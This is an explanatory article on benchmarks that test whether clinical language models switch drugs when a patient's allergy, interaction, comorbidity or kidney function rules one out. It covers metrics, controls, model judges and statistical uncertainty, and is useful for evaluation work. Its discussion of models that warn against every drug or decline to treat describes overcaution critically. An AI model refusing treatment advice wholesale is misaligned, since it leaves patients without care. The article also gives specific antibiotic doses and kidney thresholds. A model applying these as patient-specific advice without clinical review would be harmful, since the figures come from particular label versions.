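# Testing whether clinical language models change a treatment when a patient's circumstances rule it out

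## Why a suitable drug can become the wrong choice

To choose a medicine, a doctor has to judge which drugs work against the disease and which of those the patient can take. An allergy, a second illness, another medicine or failing kidneys can rule out a drug that would otherwise be the standard choice. Doctors and patients now put treatment questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have begun to test whether the models change their answer when a case includes such a fact. These tests measure what a model picks in written cases, and none of them certifies a model as safe for patients.

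A 78-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes catches pneumonia at home and is not ill enough for hospital. *Diagnosis and Treatment of Adults with Community-acquired Pneumonia* (Metlay, Waterer and colleagues, 2019), a guideline from two American medical societies, recommends amoxicillin, a penicillin, as one option for otherwise healthy adults. Because she has diabetes, it recommends a broader regimen for her, such as amoxicillin-clavulanate with azithromycin or a similar antibiotic, or levofloxacin, a fluoroquinolone, on its own. Clavulanate blocks an enzyme that some bacteria use to destroy amoxicillin. The guideline panel chose broader treatment because patients with other illnesses do worse if the first antibiotic fails, and because many of them have had earlier contact with hospitals and antibiotics, which makes resistant bacteria more likely. The American Thoracic Society updated the guideline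 in late 2025, but O'Shea (2026), in *New clinical guidance on the diagnosis and management of community-acquired pneumonia*, describes the update as an answer to four specific questions, not a complete revision.

Now suppose that a penicillin once gave her anaphylaxis, a sudden and sometimes fatal allergic reaction. That rules out amoxicillin-clavulanate. The July 2026 *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for the brand Augmentin, published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists a serious past reaction to any penicillin as a reason not to give the drug. The obvious replacement is levofloxacin, at 750 mg once a day. NICE's *Community-acquired pneumonia (adults presenting to hospital)*, a summary from England's guideline body, also lists levofloxacin for patients with a penicillin allergy in high-severity pneumonia, where the first choice is otherwise amoxicillin-clavulanate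 plus clarithromycin.

If she also has severe kidney disease, she can still take levofloxacin, but less often. Her kidneys clear about 27 mL of blood a minute, compared with about 100 in a healthy young adult. Levofloxacin leaves the body through the kidneys, so it would accumulate on the usual schedule. The dosing table for the brand Levaquin, in the October 2018 version of FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, lengthens the interval between her 750 mg doses from 24 hours to 48. If she had the kidney disease but not the allergy, she could keep taking amoxicillin-clavulanate, but at 500 or 250 mg every 12 hours and never as the 875 mg tablet.

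### The terms, with examples

An *indication* is a use for which a regulator has approved a drug, and it can carry conditions. Augmentin is indicated for infections of the lower airways only when the doctor has confirmed or suspects that the bacteria make an enzyme that destroys amoxicillin. According to the label, doctors should not use Augmentin if laboratory results show that plain amoxicillin would work.

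RAPS's *Pharmaceutical Labeling in the US*, a handbook chapter from a society of regulatory professionals, defines a *contraindication* as a situation in which the risk of a drug clearly outweighs its potential benefit. Under this definition, only known hazards count, not theoretical ones. Doctors call a contraindication *absolute* when nothing about the case could justify the drug, and *relative* when the risk might be worth taking. For example, anaphylaxis after penicillin is an absolute contraindication to amoxicillin-clavulanate for ordinary purposes. Being over 60 raises the risk of a torn tendon from levofloxacin, but it is at most a relative contraindication, and many people over 60 take the drug.

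A *comorbidity* is another illness that the patient has alongside the one under treatment, such as diabetes in the pneumonia case. Myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, is a more serious example because fluoroquinolones can make the weakness worse, and some patients have needed a ventilator or died. RemedyRepack's *Levofloxacin tablets, for oral use* (2025) includes the instruction to avoid the drug in these patients in a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. But the Levaquin label lists only one formal contraindication, allergy to quinolones. A list of unsafe pairs of drugs and illnesses built from the contraindications section alone would therefore omit myasthenia gravis.

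In a *drug interaction*, one medicine alters the effect of another or adds to its harm. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is a common antibiotic for urinary infections, but it is dangerous for a patient who takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. Methotrexate blocks the body's use of folate, a vitamin that dividing cells need. Trimethoprim has a weaker effect of the same kind, and sulfamethoxazole can slow the removal of methotrexate by the kidneys. Together, the drugs can stop the bone marrow from making blood cells, and patients have died as a result. A doctor who notices the methotrexate will normally choose another antibiotic. Many other interactions can be managed without changing the drug. A patient on the blood thinner warfarin can still take the antibiotic levofloxacin if the doctor checks the patient's clotting more closely, and a patient on a magnesium antacid can take it if the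 two doses are at least two hours apart.

A drug *allergy* is a harmful immune reaction to a drug, and *cross-reactivity* means that a person allergic to one drug also reacts to a chemically related one. Penicillins and cephalosporins are chemically related, so a serious reaction to a cephalosporin also rules out Augmentin, which contains a penicillin. But the cross-reactivity is only partial, and the hospital prescribing guide *Healthcare associated pneumonia HAP including aspiration pneumonia non severe* still offers cefalexin, a cephalosporin, to patients whose penicillin allergy is not severe. It also offers them trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, but that is unsuitable for patients on methotrexate, so a patient who has the allergy and takes methotrexate has fewer options left.

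*Off-label use* means prescribing a drug for a use outside its approved indications. It is legal and common, and whether it is appropriate depends on how good the evidence is. Some doctors have proposed amoxicillin-clavulanate for tuberculosis that resists the standard drugs. According to the drug reference *Amoxicillin/Clavulanate (Monograph)*, the main American expert bodies advise against this for lack of evidence of benefit, but take a different view when the patient also receives meropenem, because clavulanate and meropenem reinforce each other. The drug is a weaker choice than the approved ones, but its off-label status does not rule it out as an allergy would.

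A *renal threshold* is the level of kidney function below which a drug needs a lower dose or becomes unsuitable, and it varies by drug. The table gives the doses from the Augmentin and Levaquin labels for an adult on the larger standard tablet of each. The labels use slightly different measures of kidney function, which the table treats as equivalent.

| Kidney function (mL per minute) | Amoxicillin-clavulanate | Levofloxacin |
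|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 875 mg every 12 hours | 750 mg every 24 hours |
| 30 to 49 | 875 mg every 12 hours | 750 mg every 48 hours |
| 20 to 29 | 500 or 250 mg every 12 hours | 750 mg every 48 hours |
| 10 to 19 | 500 or 250 mg every 12 hours | 750 mg once, then 500 mg every 48 hours |

A patient with kidney function of 40 mL a minute therefore needs a dose change for one drug but not the other. A diagnosis of "kidney disease" in the chart is not enough to decide whether to change the dose, because the decision depends on both the patient's level of kidney function and the drug.

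### How constraints differ

These are all *constraints*, facts about the patient that rule out or limit a drug. *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (2026), which introduced the ClinPivot test, calls much the same thing a "decision pivot", meaning a minimal addition to the patient's situation, such as an allergy or an interacting medicine. It treats contraindications and interactions as hard constraints, which can make a plausible treatment unsafe, and handles off-label trade-offs separately.

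The separation makes sense because a test needs a *reference answer*, the option it counts as correct, and some constraints do not supply one. Anaphylaxis after penicillin does, since the woman with pneumonia should not get amoxicillin-clavulanate. Levofloxacin is harder to judge. At 78 she has a higher risk of tendon rupture. She also has diabetes, and fluoroquinolones can disturb blood sugar, usually in diabetic patients on glucose-lowering medicines. Severe cases have ended in coma or death. Metlay and colleagues weighed such harms against the drugs' good record in trials, the low resistance to them and the rarity of serious reactions, and judged fluoroquinolones justified for outpatients with other illnesses. They also left the choice among their listed regimens to an assessment of each patient's risks, so two competent doctors could prescribe differently for her.

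A constraint that rules out one drug can also affect the rest of the treatment. In high-severity pneumonia, NICE suggests that doctors consider adding a corticosteroid (an anti-inflammatory hormone drug) to the antibiotic. For patients with a penicillin allergy, it recommends levofloxacin, a fluoroquinolone, but the British medicines regulator warns against combining fluoroquinolones with corticosteroids. A doctor who correctly switches to levofloxacin but keeps the corticosteroid therefore creates the combination the regulator warns against. If a fluoroquinolone is also unsuitable, for example because the patient has myasthenia gravis, NICE names no other drug and advises doctors to consult a local microbiologist.

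Constraints differ, too, in how visible they are. A chart may state "severe kidney disease" outright, or it may give only a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. Doctors often turn the blood test into an estimate of kidney function with the Cockcroft-Gault formula:

clearance (mL per minute) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for a woman

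Suppose the woman in the example weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL, which is only modestly above normal. The formula gives 62 × 58 ÷ 115.2 × 0.85, or about 27. For a 30-year-old man who weighs 85 kg and has the same creatinine, it gives about 81, and he can have the full dose of either drug. The words "kidney disease" might not appear in either chart. To find the constraint, a reader has to combine the creatinine value with age, sex and weight, then compare the result with the drug's threshold.

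Most discussion of drug safety concerns *activation*, a change in the patient that makes a safety rule apply, such as a new allergy, a new medicine or a fall in kidney function. *Deactivation* is a change that makes the rule stop applying. Someone whose kidneys fail during a bad infection may recover a few weeks later, and she can take the 875 mg tablet again once her kidney function is back above 30 mL a minute. A patient who stopped methotrexate years ago is no longer at risk of an interaction with it, even if an old clinic letter still mentions it. A prescriber who keeps avoiding the better drug in these cases is also making a mistake, though nobody is likely to report it.

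Sometimes the prescribing guidance changes rather than the patient's circumstances. The July 2026 revision of the Augmentin label removed renal impairment from the contraindications. Patients with severe impairment still should not receive the extended-release tablets, but they can take the ordinary tablets at a reduced dose. A test with answers taken from an older label could penalize a model for following the current one.

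### Allergy labels that prove wrong

A penicillin allergy is a clear reason to avoid penicillin, but the allergies listed in hospital records are often false. In a clinical review, *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues (2026) report that about one in ten hospital patients has a penicillin allergy on record, and that fewer than one in ten of those records reflects a clinically significant allergy. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, about 100 would have a recorded allergy, and fewer than ten of them would have a clinically significant one.

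Most of the allergy labels are old. A child had a rash or an upset stomach while taking an antibiotic, or a parent mentioned an allergy in the family, and the entry stayed in the record for decades without anyone testing for the allergy. The note beside it often reads "rash" or "unknown", with no date or severity. Such an entry does not obviously meet the Augmentin contraindication, which concerns *serious* reactions such as anaphylaxis, but it does not show that the drug is safe for the patient either. The drug's label calls for careful inquiry into earlier reactions before treatment starts.

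Doctors can test whether a penicillin allergy label is correct. PEN-FAST, a short scoring rule based on the patient's history, identifies people at low risk, who can then take a dose of penicillin under supervision. The rule was derived and validated in a group of more than 600 adults, and fewer than 1% of the low-risk patients in that group reacted to the test dose. If a patient doesn't react, the label is removed and penicillin is no longer ruled out. The label can also be removed without a formal test when the record shows that the patient later took amoxicillin without harm.

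Leaving a false penicillin allergy label in place harms patients. Elkhalifa and colleagues write that patients with the label more often receive vancomycin, fluoroquinolones and other substitutes, and have more *Clostridioides difficile* infections (a severe bowel infection that can follow antibiotics), longer stays and higher bills. They stress that withholding penicillin from people who could take it is common and does damage across a whole population, but goes unnoticed, unlike the rare case in which someone with a true allergy is given the drug.

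A language model that avoids penicillin whenever the word "allergy" appears would get full marks on a test made up only of true allergies, but it would choose a worse antibiotic for many real patients. Often the best next step is to ask what the reaction was, and a model can't give that answer if the test only lets it choose from a list of five drugs.

### Recalling a fact and acting on it

A *language model* is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. With further training, it can answer questions, summarise a patient's record or suggest a treatment. Researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. In medicine, many of these questions come from licensing exams or imitate them. A *multiple-choice medical exam question* describes a patient in a paragraph, asks for the diagnosis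 or the best next treatment, and gives four or five options, one of which counts as correct. Current models answer most of these questions correctly.

A high score of that kind shows that a model can retrieve many medical facts, including which drugs treat which diseases. Prescribing also requires checking that the patient can take the drug. Let I(D) be the set of drugs that treat disease D, and B(p) the set of drugs that the facts about patient p rule out. A sound choice is in I(D) but not in B(p). A model that ignores B(p) and always picks the same drug from I(D) will be right about every patient who can take that drug. If most of a benchmark's questions concern such patients, the model will score well, and readers won't be able to tell from the score that it ignores B(p).

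The gap shows only when the favourite is in B(p). Testers can arrange this by taking a *base case*, such as the woman with pneumonia and diabetes, and adding one constraint to produce a *changed case*. The treatment that suited the base case is the *original drug*. If the constraint makes that drug unsafe or unsuitable, it becomes the *banned drug*, which usually stays on the list of options as a tempting wrong answer.

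A model has to complete several steps to get the changed case right, and it can fail at any of them. It has to notice the allergy among the paragraph's other details and connect it to the drug, although neither "Augmentin" nor "amoxicillin-clavulanate" contains the word "penicillin". It then has to give the allergy more weight than the strong association between pneumonia and the usual antibiotic, and find a replacement that the patient can take. A model may correctly answer separate questions about whether amoxicillin-clavulanate is a penicillin and whether a patient with penicillin anaphylaxis should have it, but still prescribe it when the two facts are far apart in a long case, so such questions would not reveal the failure.

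Some exam questions mention an allergy, but these don't help much either. Suppose one describes the 78-year-old woman, includes her anaphylaxis to penicillin, and has levofloxacin as its reference answer. A model that picks levofloxacin gets the mark, but it could have done so without using the allergy, because her diabetes already made levofloxacin an acceptable choice. To find out whether the model used the allergy, a tester has to present the case with and without it and compare the two choices. A third version is also useful, in which the chart says that she took amoxicillin last year without trouble and that the old allergy label was a mistake. In that version, the model should be willing to give her amoxicillin-clavulanate.

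## Scoring a choice after one drug has been ruled out

A model's answer to a changed case can be the reference answer, the banned drug or some other wrong option. Accuracy counts the last two as equally wrong. But for a woman with a penicillin allergy, a penicillin that causes anaphylaxis is a much worse mistake than a weak antibiotic. Researchers therefore use several scores together, and most of them can mislead on their own.

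The notation mostly follows *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?*, the ClinPivot paper. For a disease d, a₀ is the original drug and p is the constraint that turns the base case into the changed case. (In the formula for a sound choice above, p stood for the whole patient.) C is the list of options, B is the subset of C that p makes unsafe or unsuitable, and y is the reference answer to the changed case. For the woman with pneumonia, a₀ is amoxicillin-clavulanate, p is her past anaphylaxis and y is levofloxacin. If C also includes plain amoxicillin, B contains both penicillins. The model picks option u in the base case and option v in the changed case.

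### Four scores for linked cases

accuracy = changed cases with v = y ÷ all changed cases

avoidance rate = changed cases with v outside B ÷ changed cases in which B is not empty

pair accuracy = pairs with u = a₀ and v = y ÷ all pairs

retention = pairs with u = a₀ and v = a₀ ÷ pairs with u = a₀

Retention measures how often a model that chose correctly in the base case keeps that choice after the constraint has made it wrong. The formula assumes that the constraint rules out the original drug in every pair.

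Pair accuracy predates its use in medicine. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed testing language models on small groups of nearly identical inputs and giving credit only when a model gets every member of a group right. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) illustrates the idea with two questions, one about which of two plant genera has more species and the other about which has fewer. A model that always names the first genus gets one question right but no credit for the pair.

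Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, give a formal condition for retention, though they wrote it for diagnosis. They take a control case xᶜ with the correct diagnosis y_gt, and replace the findings that set this diagnosis apart with findings that point to a competing disease. The result is a trap case xᵗ, in which y_gt is now wrong. A model f shows the "Einstellung effect", a psychologists' term for staying with a familiar solution that no longer fits, if and only if

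f(xᶜ) = y_gt and f(xᵗ) = y_gt

Their main score, the Bias Trap Rate, is the share of correctly diagnosed control cases for which the model gives the same diagnosis in the trap case. Replacing y_gt with a₀ turns this score into retention. Retention doesn't fit treatment cases perfectly, because they can rule out several drugs at once. For example, a model might switch from amoxicillin-clavulanate to plain amoxicillin when the allergy rules out both. Retention doesn't count this error because the model changed its answer, but the avoidance rate does.

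Retention also depends on how many base cases a model gets right, so a low retention rate means little without the base accuracy. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 diagnosed 54% of the control cases correctly. In those pairs, it kept the old diagnosis in 52% of the trap cases (the Bias Trap Rate), found the new one in 29% and gave a third diagnosis in the other 19%. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had a lower Bias Trap Rate of 37%, but it diagnosed only 15% of the control cases correctly. It solved both cases in 3% of all pairs, compared with 16% for GPT-5.

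### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each answer 100 pairs, and the constraint in every changed case bans only the original drug. The counts below are invented.

| | Right drug in changed case | Banned drug | Another drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, base case right | 50 | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| Model X, base case wrong | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Model Y, base case right | 50 | 2 | 8 | 60 |
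| Model Y, base case wrong | 5 | 3 | 32 | 40 |

Both models get 55 of the 100 changed cases right (55% accuracy) and solve 50 complete pairs (50% pair accuracy). But X picks the banned drug 31 times and Y only 5 times, so their avoidance rates are 69% and 95%. Retention is 30 out of 90 (33%) for X and 2 out of 60 (3%) for Y. A benchmark that combined the base and changed cases into one accuracy figure would rank X above Y, 72.5% to 57.5%, even though X picks the banned drug about six times as often.

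Base and changed accuracy limit the possible pair accuracy, which helps to explain the tie. Pair accuracy cannot be higher than the lower of the two or less than their sum minus 100%. For X, the possible range is 45 to 55%, so its score of 50% gives almost no information beyond the two accuracies. For Y, the range is 15 to 55%, and its 50% is close to the top because almost all the changed cases it answered correctly were in pairs where it also chose the right original drug.

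Y is still not clearly the better model. In the 100 base cases, where the patient has no constraint, Y chooses wrongly 40 times and X 10 times. If an ordinary wrong answer counts as 1 penalty point and a banned drug as h points, then X gets 31h + 14 points in the changed cases and Y gets 5h + 40, so Y does better whenever a banned drug is worse than an ordinary error. If base cases count equally, Y does better only when h exceeds about 2.2. If only one patient in ten has such a constraint, h has to exceed about 11. The ranking therefore depends on how harmful the banned drug is and how common the constraint is among the patients who will use the model, and the test measures neither.

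Some answers in the "another drug" column would leave the pneumonia untreated, but others may be reasonable second choices that the test counts as wrong because it accepts only one answer per case. A doctor who reviewed Y's 40 answers might find that its real accuracy is well above 55%.

### How avoidance rates mislead

A model that picks at random from six options, one of them banned, avoids the banned drug 83% of the time and has an accuracy of 17%. Model X avoids it only 69% of the time, even though it has far more information about treatment, because it is biased toward the original drug. If two of the six options are banned, random choice avoids them 67% of the time, so avoidance rates from tests with different numbers of options or banned drugs are not directly comparable.

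A model can also reach 100% avoidance by warning against every drug. Such a model always answers no when asked whether a drug is safe for the patient, and always picks "none of these" when asked to choose one, so it would leave every patient untreated. Accuracy can also fail to reveal this if nearly all the cases call for a warning. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, where only 5% of clinical notes record a condition and a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but identifies none of those notes.

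Sometimes the relation between two scores exposes a problem. If every case bans at least one drug, avoidance cannot be lower than accuracy, because y is never in B and each correct answer therefore also avoids the banned drugs. When a paper reports a lower avoidance rate than accuracy, as the ClinPivot paper does, the two figures must cover different cases. Suppose that a share m of the cases bans a drug. The highest possible accuracy over all cases is then

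1 − m × (1 − avoidance rate)

If half the cases include a ban (m = 0.5) and the model avoids the banned drug in 40% of them, its overall accuracy could still be as high as 70%, because it could do much better on the cases without a ban. The gap between the two figures would not mean that the model often picks correct but banned drugs, since a banned drug cannot be correct.

### Matched controls

A test needs both cases in which the drug is suitable and changed cases in which it is ruled out, so that it can catch a model that approves or rejects every drug. The suitable cases, called *matched controls*, should resemble the changed cases as closely as possible. Otherwise, if the controls all featured famous drugs and the changed cases obscure ones, for example, a model that approved only famous drugs would appear to notice constraints.

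*From Mutation to Medication* (Ashrafi and Daneshjou, 2026) tested models on cancer drugs and mutations that make tumours resistant to them. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, wrongly approved the drug in 81.4% of the resistance cases. It also approved the drug in 82.3% of the controls, so its approvals show no sign that it used the mutation.

Their solution is to compare like with like and average the differences. Sort the cases into groups g, each with changed cases and controls that concern, for instance, the same drug and equally strong evidence. Let S_g be the share of controls in which the model approves the drug, R_g the share of changed cases in which it approves the drug, and n_g the number of changed cases in the group. Then

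matched difference = Σ n_g × (S_g − R_g) ÷ Σ n_g

Suppose a model approves penicillins in 90% of controls and in 20% of 30 allergy cases, a difference of 70 points. It approves drugs that the kidneys clear in 85% of controls and in 80% of 10 kidney cases, a difference of 5 points. The matched difference weights each group by its number of cases, so it is (30 × 70 + 10 × 5) ÷ 40, or about 54 points. An unweighted average of the two differences would be 37.5 points. Because most of the cases here are allergy cases, the matched difference hides how little the model's approvals change in kidney cases, so it makes sense to report the groups separately as well.

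In the 100-pair example, each base case is the control for its changed case. The table adds three artificial models to X and Y. All figures are percentages except the matched difference, which is in percentage points.

| | Accuracy | Avoidance | Pair accuracy | Retention | Matched difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 55 | 69 | 50 | 33 | 59 |
| Model Y | 55 | 95 | 50 | 3 | 55 |
| Picks at random from six options | 17 | 83 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
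| Always picks the original drug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Always warns, names no drug | 0 | 100 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The matched difference is zero for all three artificial models. But it is slightly higher for X than for Y, because it subtracts one rate from another and Y loses as many points for rejecting suitable drugs as it gains for avoiding banned ones. Ashrafi and Daneshjou caution that their measure has this property, and they report the approval rate for controls alongside it.

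A case where a safety rule stops applying can also act as a control. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, link cases where a fact such as age or kidney function switches a rule on or off, and include "None of the above" among the options where appropriate. A model that always warns can do well when the rule is switched on but fails when it is switched off, so it gets no credit for a pair with one of each.

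All these controls involve a medically relevant difference. A model that changed its answer whenever the text changed would look sensitive to constraints without understanding them. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of advice on how urgently patients need care, therefore edited the gender or tone of its cases and kept the comparisons in which the clinicians' majority verdict stayed the same. In these, an uncertain tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on one task from 96.0% to 86.6%. A test of drug choice could similarly add an irrelevant detail, such as a past ankle sprain, to the pneumonia case. If a model switched drugs in 20% of cases when the sprain was added and in 60% when the penicillin allergy was added, some of the switches in the allergy cases would probably have little to do with the allergy.

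### Scoring written answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score exactly, because a program only has to compare the model's choice with the answer key. When a question can have several correct options, testers have to decide how much credit a partly correct answer gets. Hou and colleagues require an exact match, so a model that selects only one of two unsuitable drugs gets zero, the same as a model that selects neither. Multiple choice is easier than prescribing, because the options include a safe replacement that the model might not have produced on its own.

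In a free-text test, the model writes a plan, and a person or another model compares it with a *rubric*, a list of things that a good answer should or should not contain. For the patient on methotrexate who might receive trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection, a rubric might give one point for recognising the interaction, one for explaining the danger to the bone marrow and one for advising against the antibiotic. A model that recognises the interaction and explains the danger but prescribes the drug anyway would still get two points out of three. A rubric for drug safety should therefore make passing depend on what the model prescribes, or at least subtract points for a banned drug.

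When a scoring scheme allows half marks, models that behave differently can have the same average. Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, scores answers 0, 0.5 or 1, with half a point for a model that acknowledges the new fact but leaves its recommendation unchanged. A model that did this every time would average 0.5, and so would a model that changed the treatment correctly in half the cases and ignored the new fact in the rest. A paper should therefore report how often each mark occurred, as Turk does.

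*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) has one of the more careful schemes for weighing harm. Models write plans for cases based on real questions from doctors to specialists. Three physicians rated each possible action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the plan should include the action, and 3 or less means it should not. Getting an action wrong could cause severe harm if it is rated 1 or 9, moderate harm if 2 or 8, and mild harm if 3 or 7. These levels are weighted 24, 8 and 1. A partly correct action, such as the right drug at the wrong dose, earns half credit.

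The plan's score combines precision, the weighted share of its rated recommendations that are appropriate, with recall, the weighted share of the appropriate actions that it includes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the rubric for the woman with pneumonia, penicillin anaphylaxis and failing kidneys has three appropriate actions: give levofloxacin (weight 24), adjust the antibiotic dose to her kidneys (8) and arrange a follow-up call (1). Amoxicillin-clavulanate, a penicillin, is a severe error with weight 24. One plan gives her amoxicillin-clavulanate at a suitable kidney dose and arranges the call. Its precision and recall are both 9 ÷ 33, so its F1 is 27%. A second plan contains only levofloxacin and gets 100% precision, 73% recall and an F1 of 84%. If all actions counted equally, the first plan would score higher, at 67% to 50%. Wu and colleagues chose their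 weights from a grid of candidates because those weights kept the ranking of models stable, so the 24 is not an estimate of how much worse a severe harm is than a mild one.

Harm weights can also favor a model that declines to treat anyone. In the 100-pair example, such a model would get a penalty of 100 in the changed cases if declining counted as an ordinary error. With h at 24, X would get 758 and Y 160, so the model that declined would score better than both. NOHARM avoids this by counting omissions as harm, with the same weights as harmful actions. It also scored an imaginary "Do Nothing" response, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model tested.

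Declining is sometimes right, though, and so is asking about an allergy that the chart does not describe. A rubric can give credit for such a question, but if every question earns credit, a model can always ask one and never choose a treatment. A fairer test would pair a chart that lacks the detail with one that states it, and give credit for the question only on the first. Fixed rules can also penalize justified caution. Turk notes that some of his automatic edits introduced contradictions into charts, and that his scoring rule gives zero to a model that correctly declines to act on such a chart.

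Scorers must also decide how to treat hedged answers. Ashrafi and Daneshjou let models answer "strongly recommend", "consider", "insufficient evidence" or "do not recommend". They count the first two as approval in the matched difference, but their main safety measure counts only strong recommendations. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026), a benchmark based on hospital discussions of cancer patients, instructs its model judge never to change a score because of hedging. That rule seems sensible when a plan prescribes a ruled-out drug and merely adds a warning. It is too blunt for an answer such as "give this only if an allergist confirms that the old label is wrong", where the condition is the most important part of the advice.

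Most large free-text tests rely on model judges, because physicians cannot read thousands of plans. McKinney and colleagues advise researchers to keep the judge fixed throughout a study, to choose one from a different model family than the models under test, and to compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

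Turk's judge matched the majority of three human raters on 69 of 100 answers. Chance alone would produce about 43 matches, so its kappa was only 0.46. For NOHARM, a version of kappa that penalizes near misses less was 0.80 between the judge and physicians, and 0.78 among the physicians. The two judges' kappas are not strictly comparable, but NOHARM's judge evidently agrees much more closely with the people it replaces. Judge errors also affect pair accuracy more than plain accuracy. If a judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, both of its verdicts are right for only 81% of pairs.

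### Uncertainty in linked cases

A test with 1,000 questions seems to give a precise result. If the questions are ten versions each of 100 patients, though, it can be much less precise, because a model that misunderstands one patient's disease will probably fail several versions of the case. With k versions of each case and a correlation r between their results, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of

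1 + (k − 1) × r

compared with the same number of unrelated questions. Wu and colleagues have eleven versions of each case (the original and ten edits that should not affect the advice) and report correlations between 0.5 and 0.85. The factor is therefore between 6 and 9.5, and their 1,100 tasks give about as much information as 116 to 183 unrelated ones. The standard error, which determines the width of the error bars, is 2.4 to 3.1 times larger than a naive calculation suggests. This agrees with *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, which cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that the correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

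The common remedy is a *cluster bootstrap*. A program draws whole groups of linked cases at random, with replacement, until it has as many groups as the original test. It recalculates the score, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. The right group may be something other than the patient. Ashrafi and Daneshjou resample genes, because a model that does well on one mutation of a gene may do well on the others. In a test of drug choices built from a few safety rules, the right group might be the rule. A test with 500 cases and eight rules would then have only eight groups, and the bootstrap tends to give ranges that are too narrow with so few groups.

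Links between cases make an average less certain, but they make a comparison within pairs more certain, because the difficulty of the patient's disease affects both members and largely cancels out. Let b be the number of pairs in which a model gets only the base case right, c the number in which it gets only the changed case right, and n the number of pairs. The drop in accuracy is (b − c) ÷ n, and its standard error is

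√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Model Y has b = 10 and c = 5. Its accuracy falls by 5 points with a standard error of 3.8, so a true drop of zero is well within the margin of error. If a researcher ignored the pairing and treated the base and changed cases as separate samples, the standard error would be 7.0. Model X has b = 40 and c = 5, a drop of 35 points with a standard error of 5.7, which chance cannot plausibly explain. McNemar's test, which McKinney and colleagues list for paired yes-or-no results, uses the same two counts:

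(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. X scores 27.2 and Y 1.7.

The test can also compare two models on the same cases. Here b is the number of cases in which only X picks the banned drug, and c is the number in which only Y does. X picks it in 31 cases and Y in 5, but these totals do not show how many cases the two share. If all five of Y's cases are among X's 31, the test statistic is 26. If none are, it is 18.8. Either way, the difference in banned-drug choices is far larger than chance would produce, although the models' accuracies are identical. Retention is harder to compare because its denominator is 90 pairs for X and 60 for Y, and the easier pairs may be overrepresented in Y's 60. A better comparison uses only the pairs whose base case both models got right.

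Many models give different answers when asked the same question twice, which adds to the uncertainty. Repeated runs reduce this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions, on which a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. Comparing models question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduces the error to between 1 and 2 points. Five runs of the 100 pairs would show more reliably how X and Y handle those 100 patients, but because repetition adds no new patients, they would provide no more evidence than one run about whether the patients are typical.

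## Short cases generated from a database of drugs and diseases

Few doctors have time to write thousands of test cases. For ClinPivot (Cho, Zhang and Chunara, May 2026), a program generated 20,000 from a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between items. One link might record that levofloxacin treats pneumonia, and another that it is contraindicated in myasthenia gravis.

ClinPivot's graph follows the format of PrimeKG. *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) describes PrimeKG, which combines 20 medical databases and covers 17,080 diseases and 7,957 drugs. It has about 9,400 links from drugs to diseases they treat, 30,700 to diseases in which they are contraindicated, and 2,600 to diseases they are used for off-label. Earlier graphs mostly recorded which drugs treat which diseases, so a program could not have used them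 to find reasons against a drug.

### How the program builds a case

The program works in five steps:

1. It picks a disease d for which the graph lists at least one treatment, and samples one of the treatments as the original drug a₀.
2. It looks for a constraint p that the graph supports against a₀, or makes up an allergy to it.
3. It writes p into a short description of a patient.
4. It works out the reference answer again. In the notation used earlier, y must be in I(d), the drugs that treat the disease, but not in B, the drugs that p rules out.
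5. It assembles up to six options, which include y, usually a₀, and some plausible alternatives.

The description gives the patient's age and sex, then text about the disease, some linked symptoms and the constraint. The model under test receives only this description and the options. If the program finds no usable constraint or no safe reference drug, it discards the case.

In an invented example, the program picks bacterial pneumonia, for which the graph lists levofloxacin, doxycycline, amoxicillin and azithromycin, and samples levofloxacin as the original drug. It then finds a link marking levofloxacin as contraindicated in myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease that fluoroquinolones can worsen. The patient is therefore a 60-year-old man with a fever, a cough and a history of myasthenia gravis. From the three remaining treatments, the program selects doxycycline as the reference answer.

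| Option | Why the program might include it | Score | What a doctor might think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxycycline | Treats pneumonia, not ruled out | Right | Reasonable |
| Levofloxacin | Original drug | Wrong | Unsafe |
| Amoxicillin | Also treats pneumonia | Wrong | Reasonable |
| Azithromycin | Also treats pneumonia | Wrong | Risky, since it can also worsen myasthenia gravis |
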